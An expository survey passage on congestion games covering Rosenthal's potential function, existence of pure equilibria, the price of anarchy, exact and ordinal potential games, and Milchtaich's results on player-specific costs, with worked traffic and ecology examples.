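# Congestion games with common and player-specific costs: pure equilibria, the price of anarchy and the difficulty of computing equilibria

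## Congestion games and the terms used to study them

A congestion game is a mathematical model of participants who share resources whose cost depends on how many use them. For example, drivers share roads, computing jobs share servers, and animals share feeding grounds. Each participant considers only their own cost when choosing what to use. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973, and they have become a standard way of studying road traffic and communication networks in which no central authority directs the users.

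Kesselheim (2020), in *Introduction to Congestion Games*, begins with a network small enough to work through by hand. In traffic terms, the example has three drivers. Drivers 2 and 3 have one route each, and both routes cross the same bridge. Driver 1 can take either the bridge or a bypass. The bypass always takes 4 minutes. The bridge takes each driver 1 minute if one car uses it, 2 minutes if two do and 3 minutes if all three do. The roads to and from the bridge take no time.

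The drivers are the *players*. Each stretch of road is a *resource* (Rosenthal's term was "primary factor"), and a *strategy* is a set of resources that a player may use together, here a route. The *load* on a resource is the number of players using it. A resource's *cost function* gives the cost to each of its users at a given load; many papers call it a latency or delay function. The bridge has the cost function $c(x) = x$, and the bypass has the constant function $c(x) = 4$. A player's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources on their route.

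If driver 1 takes the bypass, the load on the bridge is 2. Driver 1's trip takes 4 minutes, and the other two drivers take 2 minutes each. If driver 1 crosses the bridge instead, its load rises to 3 and every driver takes 3 minutes. Driver 1 saves a minute by switching to the bridge and has no reason to switch back.

### The formal model

A congestion game consists of a finite set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, a finite set of resources $R$, a nonempty collection $\Sigma_i$ of subsets of $R$ for each player $i$ (that player's strategies), and a cost function $c_r$ for each resource $r$. A *profile* $S = (S_1, \dots, S_n)$ lists one strategy per player. The load on resource $r$ is $x_r(S) = |\{i : r \in S_i\}|$, and player $i$ pays

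$$C_i(S) = \sum_{r \in S_i} c_r(x_r(S)).$$

The cost of a resource depends on how many players use it, not on which ones, and is the same for all of them. These two features of the formula matter for almost everything that follows.

Papers differ in which cost functions they allow. Kesselheim accepts any integer-valued function of the load. Ackermann (2009), in *Nash Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Congestion Games*, assumes that costs never fall as the load grows. This assumption is natural for traffic but does not suit network design games, which Ackermann also describes. In those games, players who build a link together split its price equally, so each pays less when more of them share it. In other papers, players maximize payoffs instead of minimizing costs, which only changes the sign.

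### Pure and mixed equilibria

A profile $S$ is a *pure equilibrium* if no single player can lower their own cost by switching, that is, if for every player $i$ and every strategy $S'_i$ in $\Sigma_i$

$$C_i(S) \le C_i(S'_i, S_{-i}),$$

where $(S'_i, S_{-i})$ is the profile in which player $i$ plays $S'_i$ and everyone else stays put. Resources that belong to both the old and the new strategy cost the same either way, so they cancel, and the condition becomes

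$$\sum_{r \in S_i \setminus S'_i} c_r(x_r(S)) \;\le\; \sum_{r \in S'_i \setminus S_i} c_r(x_r(S) + 1).$$

The "+1" counts the switching player, who adds to the load of every resource they join. When driver 1 is on the bypass and the other two drivers are on the bridge, crossing the bridge takes 2 minutes. If driver 1 switched to the bridge, it would take 3 minutes, which is still less than the 4 minutes on the bypass, so this profile is not an equilibrium. The profile with all three drivers on the bridge is an equilibrium.

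An *improvement step* is a switch by one player that lowers that player's cost. A *best-response step* is an improvement step to the player's lowest-cost strategy, given what the others are doing. A driver whose route takes 6 minutes, and who could switch to routes taking 5 or 3 minutes, makes an improvement step by choosing either but a best-response step only by choosing the 3-minute route. A pure equilibrium is a profile from which no improvement step exists. As Ackermann spells out, this idea assumes that players care only about their own costs, know the game and the others' current choices, and do not seek a long-run advantage by anticipating how the others will react.

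A game need not have a pure equilibrium, and the usual counterexample is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each turn a penny to heads or tails. Even wins both pennies if they match, and Odd wins them if they differ. If both pennies show heads, Odd gains by turning to tails. Then Even gains by turning to tails, Odd by turning back to heads, and Even by doing the same, after which both pennies show heads again. Each of the four profiles therefore has an improvement step leading out of it, so none is a pure equilibrium.

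The players can stop cycling by randomizing. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's strategies. Players draw from their distributions independently and compare expected costs. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) defines a *mixed equilibrium* for traffic on a network as a set of mixed strategies, one per player, in which no player can lower their expected cost by moving to any fixed path. Testing fixed paths is enough because the expected cost of a mixture is an average of the expected costs of its paths. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads with probability one half.

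Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one mixed equilibrium. The proof maps each profile of mixed strategies to the set of profiles that "counter" it, meaning those in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies in the original profile. These sets are convex and the mapping has a closed graph, so by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some profile counters itself. In that profile every player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so it is an equilibrium.

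Congestion games are finite, so Nash's theorem guarantees that they have a mixed equilibrium, but the existence of a pure equilibrium needs a separate proof. The two kinds of equilibrium can also have quite different costs. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, each with cost function $c(x) = x$. If they take different roads, each has a cost of 1, and this is a pure equilibrium. If each tosses a fair coin to choose a road, that is also an equilibrium, but they choose the same road half the time, so each has an expected cost of 1.5. Ackermann considers only pure equilibria, on the ground that randomizing is not a realistic option in many applications.

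### Social cost

Stability is one thing and quality another. The *social cost* of a profile is the sum of all players' costs, which one can also add up resource by resource:

$$\sum_{i \in N} C_i(S) = \sum_{r \in R} x_r(S)\, c_r(x_r(S)).$$

For road traffic, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, interpret this quantity as total travel time in person-hours. The bridge example has only two profiles. With driver 1 on the bypass, the social cost is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, which is the optimum. With all three drivers on the bridge, which is the only equilibrium, it is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Switching to the bridge saves driver 1 a minute but delays each of the other two by a minute, and driver 1's own cost does not include those delays. The *price of anarchy* is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's social cost to the optimum, here 9/8.

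An equilibrium can be optimal. When the two drivers split between identical roads, the social cost is 2, the lowest possible. Their coin-tossing equilibrium has an expected social cost of 3, so one game can have equilibria of quite different quality.

Whether an equilibrium is optimal also depends on the measure of social cost. Hao (2024), in *Inefficiency of the Pure Nash Equilibria in Structured Congestion Games*, studies both the sum of the players' costs and the cost of the worst-off player. In the bridge example, the equilibrium is optimal by the second measure but not by the first, because the worst-off driver takes 3 minutes at the equilibrium and 4 when driver 1 takes the bypass. Most of the literature uses the sum, which is also what "social cost" means here unless otherwise stated.

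### Singleton, matroid and network games

Under the definition so far, a player's strategies can be any sets of resources. Most results depend on further structure, and three kinds come up often.

In a *singleton game* every strategy is a single resource. The standard example is load balancing, in which each player picks one server to run a job. The example of two drivers and two identical roads is also a singleton game, which is why these games are sometimes called games on parallel links.

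In a *network game* the resources are the edges of a graph, and a player's strategies are the paths from that player's origin to their destination. The bridge example is a network game. A network game with a short description can have an enormous number of strategies, which matters when computing anything about it. For example, a road with 20 successive sections, each with two parallel lanes, has 40 resources but $2^{20}$ possible paths, more than a million.

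In a *matroid game*, each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. A matroid is a combinatorial structure whose maximal sets, called *bases*, have an exchange property. Given two bases $B_1$ and $B_2$ and any resource in $B_1$ but not in $B_2$, one can replace that resource with some member of $B_2$ not already in $B_1$ and still have a base. All bases therefore have the same size. For example, a firm may need to connect three offices and be able to rent a cable between any two of them. Any two of the three cables are enough. These pairs are the *spanning trees* of a triangle, the smallest sets of edges that connect all its corners. The spanning trees of any connected graph are the bases of a matroid.

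The exchange property makes it easy for a player to find a lowest-cost base. As Ackermann explains, if a player's base does not have the lowest cost available, some swap of one resource for another lowers its cost. The player can therefore reach a lowest-cost base through single swaps. Singleton games are matroid games with bases of size one. Paths in a network generally lack the exchange property. For example, Driver 1's bypass is a single resource, while the other route consists of the bridge and the roads on either side of it, so swapping one road for another cannot turn the bypass into the bridge route.

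### Player-specific costs and weights

Everyone in the games above faces the same cost function on a given resource. A truck and a car on the same road do not, if only because the law sets them different speed limits, which is Ackermann's example. In a game with *player-specific costs* each player $i$ has their own function $c_r^i$ on each resource, and pays

$$C_i(S) = \sum_{r \in S_i} c_r^i(x_r(S)).$$

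The load is still the number of users. Suppose that at load $x$ a road takes the car $10 + x$ minutes and the truck $15 + x$. With both on the road the load is 2, so the car takes 12 minutes and the truck 17. If a second car replaced the truck, the first car would still take 12. The equilibrium condition is the same, except that each player uses their own cost functions. Social cost is still the sum of the players' costs, but one can no longer compute it by multiplying each resource's load by a single common cost.

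*Weights*, unlike player-specific costs, change how much congestion a player causes rather than how congestion affects that player. In a weighted game, the load on a resource is the total weight of its users, and all players may share one cost function. If the truck counts as three cars and the road takes everyone $10 + x$ minutes at load $x$, then the load with both the car and the truck on it is 4 and each takes 14 minutes. The car's travel time therefore depends on which vehicle it shares the road with.

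*Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) notes that two cost conventions are in use for weighted games. Under one, a player pays the sum of the costs of their resources. Under the other, they pay that sum multiplied by their weight, as a shipper with three tonnes of freight would, so the truck above would pay 42. Multiplying the costs of all a player's options by the same number does not change which is cheapest, so the pure equilibria are the same under both conventions, but the social cost differs.

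*Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996), which Ackermann credits as probably the first study of either variant, uses fish to illustrate the difference between player-specific payoffs and weights. In a 1979 experiment, six sticklebacks fed from two ends of a tank and on average divided themselves in proportion to the food supplied at each. Each fish picks one end, so this is a singleton game. Fish that differ in their taste in food, or in how much they mind the risk of predators at one end, have player-specific payoffs. If some fish eat faster and leave less for the others, the game needs weights. A game can have both features.

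If costs can fall with load, a singleton game with player-specific costs may have no pure equilibrium. Matching pennies is an example. The two resources are heads and tails, and when they choose the same one, Odd's cost rises and Even's falls. Milchtaich excludes this case by requiring that no player's payoff rise with the number of users.

### Existence, social cost and computation

Kesselheim's notes cover three questions about these games: whether a pure equilibrium exists, how costly an equilibrium can be compared with the best outcome a central planner could arrange, and whether anyone can find an equilibrium quickly. Rosenthal proved in 1973 that a pure equilibrium always exists when all players share the same cost functions. When costs are player-specific, existence depends on the strategy sets and the cost functions.

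Checking every profile of a finite game soon becomes impractical, since 30 drivers with two routes each already have more than a billion profiles, and each further driver doubles the number. An algorithm finds an equilibrium "quickly" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the game's description. Research on how quickly equilibria can be found continues, and Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan settled how hard it is to find a mixed equilibrium in a network game only in September 2026. Researchers use the word "efficient" both for equilibria with a low social cost and for algorithms with a short running time. These properties are independent, so an equilibrium with a low social cost may still be very hard to find.

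## Rosenthal's potential function and why a pure equilibrium exists

Unlike in matching pennies, players in a congestion game with common cost functions cannot keep improving forever. Every improvement step lowers the same number, called the potential, which has only finitely many possible values. *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (Rosenthal, 1973) proves that all such games have a pure equilibrium. A companion article, *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers* (1973), gives the argument for road networks.

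### The function and the effect of one switch

Rosenthal's function assigns to each profile $S$ the number

$$\Phi(S) = \sum_{r \in R} \; \sum_{k=1}^{x_r(S)} c_r(k).$$

The potential $\Phi$ is the sum, over all resources, of each resource's costs at load 1, load 2 and so on up to its current load. An unused resource contributes nothing. In the example with three drivers, a bridge costing $x$ and a bypass costing 4, $\Phi = 4 + (1 + 2) = 7$ when driver 1 takes the bypass and the other two take the bridge. When all three take the bridge, $\Phi = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6$. Switching to the bridge lowers driver 1's cost from 4 to 3 and lowers $\Phi$ by the same amount.

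The two changes are always equal. Suppose player $i$ switches from $S_i$ to $S'_i$ while the other players keep their strategies, and let $S'$ be the new profile.

- A resource in both strategies, or in neither, keeps its load, so its contribution to $\Phi$ stays the same.
- A resource in $S_i$ but not in $S'_i$ loses one user. Its inner sum loses the last term, $c_r(x_r(S))$.
- A resource in $S'_i$ but not in $S_i$ gains one user. Its inner sum gains the term $c_r(x_r(S)+1)$.

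Adding these up gives

$$\Phi(S') - \Phi(S) = \sum_{r \in S'_i \setminus S_i} c_r(x_r(S)+1) \;-\; \sum_{r \in S_i \setminus S'_i} c_r(x_r(S)).$$

This is also the change in the player's own cost, because the resources in both strategies cancel, as they do in the equilibrium condition. Therefore

$$\Phi(S') - \Phi(S) = C_i(S') - C_i(S).$$

A function with this property, for every player and every switch, is an *exact potential*.

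There is a more intuitive way to see why it works. Let the players enter an empty game one at a time, each paying on entry whatever their resources cost at that moment, with themselves included in the load. The $k$-th player to join resource $r$ pays $c_r(k)$, so the entry payments add up to $\Phi(S)$ whatever the order of entry. If player $i$ enters last, that player's entry payment is their actual cost $C_i(S)$, and the earlier payments depend only on what the others chose. Hence

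$$\Phi(S) = C_i(S) + Q_i(S_{-i}),$$

where $Q_i$ does not involve player $i$'s strategy. When player $i$ switches, only the first term changes. Kukushkin (2016), in *A universal construction generating potential games*, uses a decomposition of this form to find potentials for a wider class of games.

### Existence and the finite improvement property

A finite game has finitely many profiles, so at least one of them minimizes $\Phi$. If a player could lower their cost at that profile by switching strategies, the switch would lower $\Phi$ too, which is impossible at a minimum. The profile is therefore a pure equilibrium, and this is how Rosenthal proved the theorem.

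The potential also guarantees that players reach a pure equilibrium through improvement steps. Each step lowers $\Phi$, so no profile can repeat. Since there are finitely many profiles, every sequence of improvement steps must end, which is called the *finite improvement property*. It can end only at a pure equilibrium, because otherwise some player could still improve. Players can move in any order and need not choose their best available step, but they must move one at a time. If two drivers share one of two identical roads and both switch at once, they meet again on the other road and can repeat this forever. The proof gives no useful bound on the number of steps, which can be very large.

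For singleton games with common costs that never fall with load, Milchtaich also proves the finite improvement property without a potential. Suppose a sequence of improvement steps returned to its starting profile. Consider the resources whose loads vary along the way, and take the highest cost that any of them reaches. Because costs do not fall with load, at some point a resource has this cost just after a player joins it. That player came from another of these resources and switched to lower their cost, so the resource they left had an even higher cost, which is a contradiction. Unlike Rosenthal's proof, this one relies on costs never falling with load.

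### What the theorem assumes

Rosenthal's road model assumes that costs are nonnegative and never fall with traffic, but Rosenthal remarks that the proof uses neither assumption. The calculation above never compares a resource's cost at two loads, so the theorem also covers games in which players split the price of a link and each user's share falls as more players join. If a link costs 12, each of its $x$ users pays $c(x) = 12/x$. With three users, the link adds $12 + 6 + 4 = 22$ to the potential, although together they pay only 12.

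The proof requires each player to control a single unit of traffic. Rosenthal gives a counterexample in which a taxi dispatcher routes two vehicles to minimize the sum of their costs and shares the network with an ordinary driver. Every vehicle can set out on road 1 or road 2. When the driver starts on road 1, the dispatcher does best to split the taxis between the roads, for a total cost of 11 rather than 12 with both on road 2. The driver then prefers road 2, at a cost of 6 instead of 7. The dispatcher responds by sending both taxis by road 2 (14 instead of 15), and the driver returns to road 1 (5 instead of 7). The cycle then repeats, so the game has no pure equilibrium. When the dispatcher moves one taxi, the resulting change in the other taxi's delay also affects the dispatcher's cost, and $\Phi$ omits that effect.

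Each user must also add the same amount to the load. Suppose a road's cost equals the total weight on it, and a car weighs 1 and a truck 2. The entry payments are 1 and 3 if the car enters first, but 2 and 3 if the truck does, so their total depends on the order. Kukushkin shows that having interchangeable users is close to necessary for an exact potential. In the games Kukushkin studies, all users of a resource receive the same payoff from it, but that payoff may depend on who they are. If it depends on who they are even when some potential users are absent, adding the resource to a suitable congestion game produces a game without an exact potential. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) similarly concludes that its model, in which traffic consists of infinitely many negligible players, has a potential if and only if players contribute equally to congestion.

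That continuous kind of traffic is where the potential came from. Earlier transport models, which Rosenthal traces to work by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten in 1956, treat traffic as a divisible fluid and find its equilibrium by minimizing

$$\sum_{r} \int_0^{x_r} c_r(t)\,dt.$$

Rosenthal's double sum is the counterpart for whole vehicles, and the two agree when the continuous cost functions are suitable step functions. Otherwise the fluid model can predict traffic poorly. In one of Rosenthal's examples, six drivers leave the same place for six different destinations. Each can take a direct road of their own, which costs $40x^2$ at load $x$, or a route over a shared road, which costs $7 + x$. The fluid solution splits each driver equally between the two routes, which puts a load of 3 on the shared road and makes both options cost 10. But the direct road costs a whole driver 40 and the shared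 road never costs more than 13, so at the only equilibrium all six take the shared road.

### Rosenthal's example with two equilibria

Every minimum of the potential is an equilibrium, but some games also have equilibria that are not minima. Rosenthal shows this with two players and six resources. Resources 1 and 2 each cost $x^2$, resources 3, 4 and 5 cost nothing, and resource 6 costs 1. Player 1 chooses between $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, and player 2 between $\{1,5\}$ and $\{2,6\}$. In effect, both players choose between resources 1 and 2, and player 2 has an extra cost of 1 for using resource 2.

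| Player 1 | Player 2 | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Potential | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3} | {1,5} | 4 | 4 | 5 | no |
| {1,3} | {2,6} | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| {2,4} | {1,5} | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| {2,4} | {2,6} | 4 | 5 | 6 | no |

At the profile with potential 3, player 2 would be better off if the players exchanged resources 1 and 2, but neither player can make the exchange alone. If player 1 moves first, both are on resource 2 and player 1's cost rises from 1 to 4. If player 2 moves first, both are on resource 1 and player 2's cost rises from 2 to 4. No single switch lowers the potential, so the profile is a local minimum, and the global minimum is two switches away.

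The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Let player 1 choose $\{1,3\}$ with probability $p$ and player 2 choose $\{1,5\}$ with probability $q$. Player 2's expected cost is $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$ for $\{1,5\}$ and $1 + p + 4(1-p) = 5 - 3p$ for $\{2,6\}$. These are equal when $p = 2/3$. Player 1's expected cost is $1 + 3q$ for $\{1,3\}$ and $4 - 3q$ for the other strategy, and these are equal when $q = 1/2$. At this equilibrium, the expected costs are 2.5 for player 1 and 3 for player 2, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium.

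*Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that all pure equilibria have the same potential if every player chooses one resource from the same list and costs never fall with load. Every equilibrium is then a global minimum of the potential. This result does not cover Rosenthal's example, where the surcharge applies only to player 2 and the players therefore have different options.

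### Exact, ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley turned Rosenthal's device into a general theory in *Potential Games* (1996). They start from an arbitrary game and ask whether one function of the profile can keep track of every player's incentive to switch. Their definitions differ in how closely it has to do so. In terms of costs, for every switch by a single player $i$ from a profile $S$ to a profile $S'$:

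- for an *exact potential*, $\Phi(S') - \Phi(S) = C_i(S') - C_i(S)$;
- for an *ordinal potential*, $\Phi(S') < \Phi(S)$ if and only if $C_i(S') < C_i(S)$;
- for a *generalized ordinal potential*, $\Phi(S') < \Phi(S)$ whenever $C_i(S') < C_i(S)$, with no condition on switches that do not lower the player's cost.

An exact potential is unique up to a constant, because any profile can be reached from any other by changing one player's strategy at a time, and the definition fixes how much the potential changes at each step. Suppose two players take turns switching between two strategies each, while everyone else stays fixed, until they have passed through all four profiles and returned to the first. If the game has an exact potential, the changes in the moving players' costs must sum to zero around this cycle, since the potential returns to its starting value. As Kukushkin notes, Monderer and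 Shapley proved that a game has an exact potential if this sum is zero for every such cycle.

Two drivers choosing between two identical roads illustrate the difference between exact and ordinal potentials. A road used by $x$ drivers has cost $x$ for driver 1 and $2x$ for driver 2, perhaps because driver 2 minds delay twice as much. Both start on the first road. Driver 1 moves to the second road, lowering her cost by 1, and driver 2 follows, raising his by 2. They then return to the first road in the same order, with the same changes in cost. The four changes sum to $-1 + 2 - 1 + 2 = 2$, but an exact potential would require them to sum to 0, so the game has none. It does have an ordinal potential. Doubling driver 2's costs does not alter which road he prefers, so the potential for the game in which both drivers have cost $x$ still falls exactly when the moving driver's cost falls.

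Ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials differ on switches that leave the moving player's cost unchanged. Suppose that, going around a square of four profiles, the first three switches each lower the moving player's cost and the fourth leaves it unchanged. An ordinal potential would have to fall on the first three switches and stay level on the fourth, so it could not return to its starting value, and therefore none exists. A generalized ordinal potential can exist because it may rise on the fourth switch.

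A finite game has the finite improvement property exactly when it has a generalized ordinal potential, the weakest of these notions. If it has such a potential, improvement steps cannot cycle. For the converse, Milchtaich assigns to each profile the number of profiles from which some sequence of improvement steps leads to it. If an improvement step goes from $S$ to $S'$, every profile that leads to $S$ also leads to $S'$. So does $S$ itself, which is not included in its own count because there are no cycles. The count therefore rises with each improvement step, and its negative is a generalized ordinal potential. Computing this potential involves examining the whole game, so the construction is mainly of theoretical use.

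### Every finite exact potential game is a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse of Rosenthal's result: every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game. This means that each player's strategies can be matched one-to-one with sets of resources without changing any player's cost in any profile. Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues gave an easier proof in *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (1999).

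The idea is to split the game into two simpler ones, a split that *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* uses to characterize potential games. If $\Phi$ is an exact potential, $C_i$ and $\Phi$ change by the same amount whenever player $i$ switches. Their difference therefore does not depend on player $i$'s own strategy, and

$$C_i(S) = \Phi(S) + D_i(S_{-i}).$$

The first term describes a *coordination game*, in which all players have the same cost. The second describes a *dummy game*, in which a player's own choice does not affect that player's cost. It is enough to build resources for each part and combine them.

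For the coordination game, we create one resource $r_T$ for every profile $T$. A strategy of player $i$ includes $r_T$ exactly when player $i$ plays that strategy in $T$. For example, if two players each choose heads or tails, the resource for "heads, tails" is in player 1's heads strategy and player 2's tails strategy. All $n$ players use $r_T$ when they play $T$, and in any other profile at least one does not. The resource $r_T$ costs $\Phi(T)$ at load $n$ and nothing at lower loads, so each player's cost is $\Phi(T)$ when the profile is $T$.

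For the dummy game, we create a resource for every player $i$ and every combination $T_{-i}$ of the others' strategies. Player $i$ uses it under all strategies, and any other player $j$ uses it under all strategies except $T_j$. Player $i$ is therefore alone on the resource exactly when the others play $T_{-i}$. The resource costs $D_i(T_{-i})$ at load 1 and nothing at higher loads. Player $i$ thus incurs a cost of $D_i(T_{-i})$ when the others play $T_{-i}$, and the other players never incur a cost from this resource because they never use it without player $i$.

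The construction needs $2^n + n2^{n-1}$ resources for a game with $n$ players and two strategies each, which is 8 for two players and more than 17 billion for 30. The theorem therefore establishes which games congestion games can represent, but it does not provide a practical way to write those games as congestion games.

In a network congestion game, the resources are the edges of a network. According to *Representation of finite games as network congestion games*, a finite game can be represented as an unweighted network game with common costs if and only if it has an exact potential. With player-specific costs, every finite game can be represented as a network game. This includes matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium, so a network game with player-specific costs need not have one.

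### Potential and social cost

Players who reach a minimum of the potential have not necessarily minimized their total cost. With linear costs $c_r(x) = a_r x$, where $a_r \ge 0$, the social cost is $\sum_r a_r x_r^2$. Since $1 + 2 + \dots + x = x(x+1)/2$, the potential is

$$\Phi(S) = \sum_r a_r \frac{x_r(x_r+1)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} C_i(S) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_r a_r x_r.$$

The last sum is the players' total cost if each had their resources to themselves. Minimizing the potential therefore minimizes the social cost plus this uncongested cost, and the extra term favors routes with a low cost when empty, even if they are crowded.

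The bridge example fits this form if the bypass costs $4x$ instead of a constant 4, which doesn't change any driver's cost because only driver 1 can use the bypass. With driver 1 on the bypass, the social cost is 8 and the uncongested cost is $4 + 1 + 1 = 6$, so the potential is $(8 + 6)/2 = 7$. With everyone on the bridge, the social cost is 9 and the uncongested cost is 3, so the potential is $(9 + 3)/2 = 6$. Putting everyone on the bridge therefore minimizes the potential but not the social cost.

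Joining a resource that already has $x$ users adds $a_r(x+1)$ to the potential, which is the new user's cost. It adds $a_r(x+1)^2 - a_r x^2 = a_r(2x+1)$ to the social cost. The difference, $a_r x$, is the extra cost to the existing users. The potential excludes this amount because, when a player moves, the potential must change by exactly the change in that player's own cost.

When costs are linear, the uncongested cost is never more than the social cost, so the potential still lies between half the social cost and the full social cost. A profile that minimizes the potential therefore costs at most twice the optimum, so every game with linear common costs has at least one pure equilibrium within that factor. Other equilibria of the same game may cost more.

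For general cost functions, the potential is the social cost of an altered game in which the average of $c_r(1), \dots, c_r(x)$ replaces each $c_r(x)$. Multiplying this average by the $x$ users gives the inner sum in Rosenthal's formula. Bilò and colleagues use a reduction of this kind to apply algorithms for social cost to the potential. For linear costs, the average is $a_r(x+1)/2$, which grows half as fast with load as the true cost.

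### Where the proof fails for player-specific costs

The proof requires that when a player leaves a resource, the resource's inner sum falls by exactly that player's cost there. With common costs, the sum loses its last term, $c_r(x_r(S))$, which is the cost to every user, so it does not matter who leaves. With player-specific costs, the sum would have to fall by $c_r^i(x_r(S))$ if player $i$ left and by $c_r^j(x_r(S))$ if player $j$ left, and one term cannot in general equal both.

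Some differences between players still allow a potential function. In the earlier example, a road takes a car $10 + x$ minutes and a truck $15 + x$. If the car enters first, their times on entry are 11 minutes for the car and 17 for the truck. If the truck enters first, they are 16 for the truck and 12 for the car. The total is 28 in either order because the vehicles' times differ by a fixed 5 minutes at any load, and one can add such constants to the potential separately. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* (Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues, 2007) studies games with this kind of difference.

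The proof fails when the players' costs rise with load at different rates. If a road with $x$ drivers costs driver 1 $x$ and driver 2 $2x$, their costs on entry add up to $1 + 4 = 5$ when driver 1 enters first and $2 + 2 = 4$ when driver 2 does. The two drivers' joint contribution to the potential would have to be 5 for the potential to change correctly when driver 2 leaves, but 4 for it to change correctly when driver 1 leaves.

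## Players with their own cost functions, one resource each

A game can lack Rosenthal's potential and still have a pure equilibrium. In 1996 Milchtaich proved that a game with player-specific costs always has one if each player uses a single resource, all players add equally to the load, and no player's cost on a resource falls as its load rises. The proof also gives a fast method of finding an equilibrium. However, these games do not always have the finite improvement property, and players who keep switching to their lowest-cost resource can repeat the same sequence of moves forever.

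Let $c^i_j(x)$ be player $i$'s cost on resource $j$ at load $x$, let $s_i$ be the resource that player $i$ uses, and let $r$ be the number of resources. A profile is a pure equilibrium if

$$c^i_{s_i}(x_{s_i}) \le c^i_j(x_j+1) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every resource } j \ne s_i.$$

Milchtaich lets every player choose any resource. This hardly restricts the model, because setting a player's cost for a resource prohibitively high keeps that player off it.

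The motive came partly from ecology. Ecologists say that animals have an *ideal free distribution* when each has settled in the feeding patch that suits it best, given how crowded the patches are. The term assumes that the animals know how good each patch is ("ideal") and can enter any patch on equal terms with the residents ("free"). The six sticklebacks in the 1979 experiment had on average reached such a distribution. If the animals are all alike, Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that an ideal free distribution exists. Milchtaich's theorem also covers animals with different preferences, provided that animals in the same patch feed at the same rate. Around the same time, Quint and Shubik (1994) studied a similar model in *A Model of Migration*, in which animals choose territories, and showed that shortsighted moves lead them to a pure equilibrium.

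### Two resources

With only two resources, every sequence of improvement steps ends, whatever the players' cost functions. Suppose instead that some sequence returned to its starting profile. The load on resource 2 varies along the way, so at some point a player $i$ joins it and brings it to its highest load in the whole cycle, $\bar{x}_2$. Since the two loads always add up to $n$, resource 1 is then at its lowest load, $\underline{x}_1$. Player $i$ gained by switching, so

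$$c^i_2(\bar{x}_2) < c^i_1(\underline{x}_1 + 1).$$

At any other point in the cycle, resource 2 has at most $\bar{x}_2$ users and resource 1 has at least $\underline{x}_1$. Costs never fall with load, so player $i$'s cost of staying on resource 2 is at most the left-hand side, and the cost of returning to resource 1 is at least the right-hand side. Player $i$ therefore never returns. This is a contradiction, because the cycle ends at its starting profile, in which player $i$ was on resource 1.

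The argument needs two resources in total. It is not enough for each player to have two options, as the three-player example below shows.

### A cycle of best responses

With three resources, two players are enough for an endless sequence of improvement steps. Suppose player 1's cost on resource 1 is 1 if alone there and 4 if sharing, while its cost at any load is 2 on resource 2 and 3 on resource 3. Player 2 has the same costs with resources 1 and 2 interchanged. Let player 1 start on resource 3 and player 2 on resource 2. Player 1 moves to resource 2, which raises player 2's cost from 1 to 4, and player 2 moves to resource 3. Player 1 then moves to resource 1, but player 2 follows and raises player 1's cost there from 1 to 4. Player 1 returns to resource 3 and player 2 to resource 2, so both are back where they started. Every move lowers the mover's cost, but the cycle can continue only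 because each player passes over a cheaper resource in two of its three moves.

Two players who always move to a best response cannot cycle. A move to resource $j$ raises the load on $j$ alone, so it makes the other player worse off only if that player is already on $j$. This must happen at some point in an endless sequence, because otherwise the players' costs would keep falling forever. The player who has just moved is at a best response, so the other player moves next and leaves $j$. This does not raise the cost of $j$ for the player who stays, and it does not lower the cost of any other resource, because only $j$ loses a user. Both players are then at a best response, so the sequence ends.

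Three players can cycle even with best responses. In Milchtaich's numerical example, written here as costs, player $i$ pays

$$c^i_j(x) = \big((j-i) \bmod 3\big)\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{x}\right) \quad \text{for } j \ne i,$$

and 10 on resource $i$, which is too expensive ever to use. That leaves each player two resources. On one of them, the factor $(j-i) \bmod 3$ is 2, so the cost is $-2/3$ for a player alone and $1/3$ for each of two players. On the other the factor is 1, and these costs are $-1/3$ and $1/6$. So each player would most like to have the first resource alone, but if it comes to sharing, the second is better. The first resource is 3 for player 1, 1 for player 2 and 2 for player 3. (The negative costs are harmless. Each player always uses exactly one resource, so adding 1 to every cost would change no comparison.)

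The cycle has six steps. A profile such as $(2,1,1)$ lists the resources of players 1, 2 and 3 in order, and the last column shows a different step available at the same profile.

| Profile | Step in the cycle | Cost before | Cost after | Alternative step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,1) | player 1 moves to 3 | −1/3 | −2/3 | player 2 moves to 3, giving (2,3,1) |
| (3,1,1) | player 2 moves to 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | player 3 moves to 2, giving (3,1,2) |
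| (3,3,1) | player 3 moves to 2 | −1/3 | −2/3 | player 1 moves to 2, giving (2,3,1) |
| (3,3,2) | player 1 moves to 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | player 2 moves to 1, giving (3,1,2) |
| (2,3,2) | player 2 moves to 1 | −1/3 | −2/3 | player 3 moves to 1, giving (2,3,1) |
| (2,1,2) | player 3 moves to 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | player 1 moves to 3, giving (3,1,2) |

The last step in the cycle leads back to $(2,1,1)$. Every step is a best response, because the only other resource open to the moving player costs 10. The game therefore has no potential, not even a generalized ordinal one.

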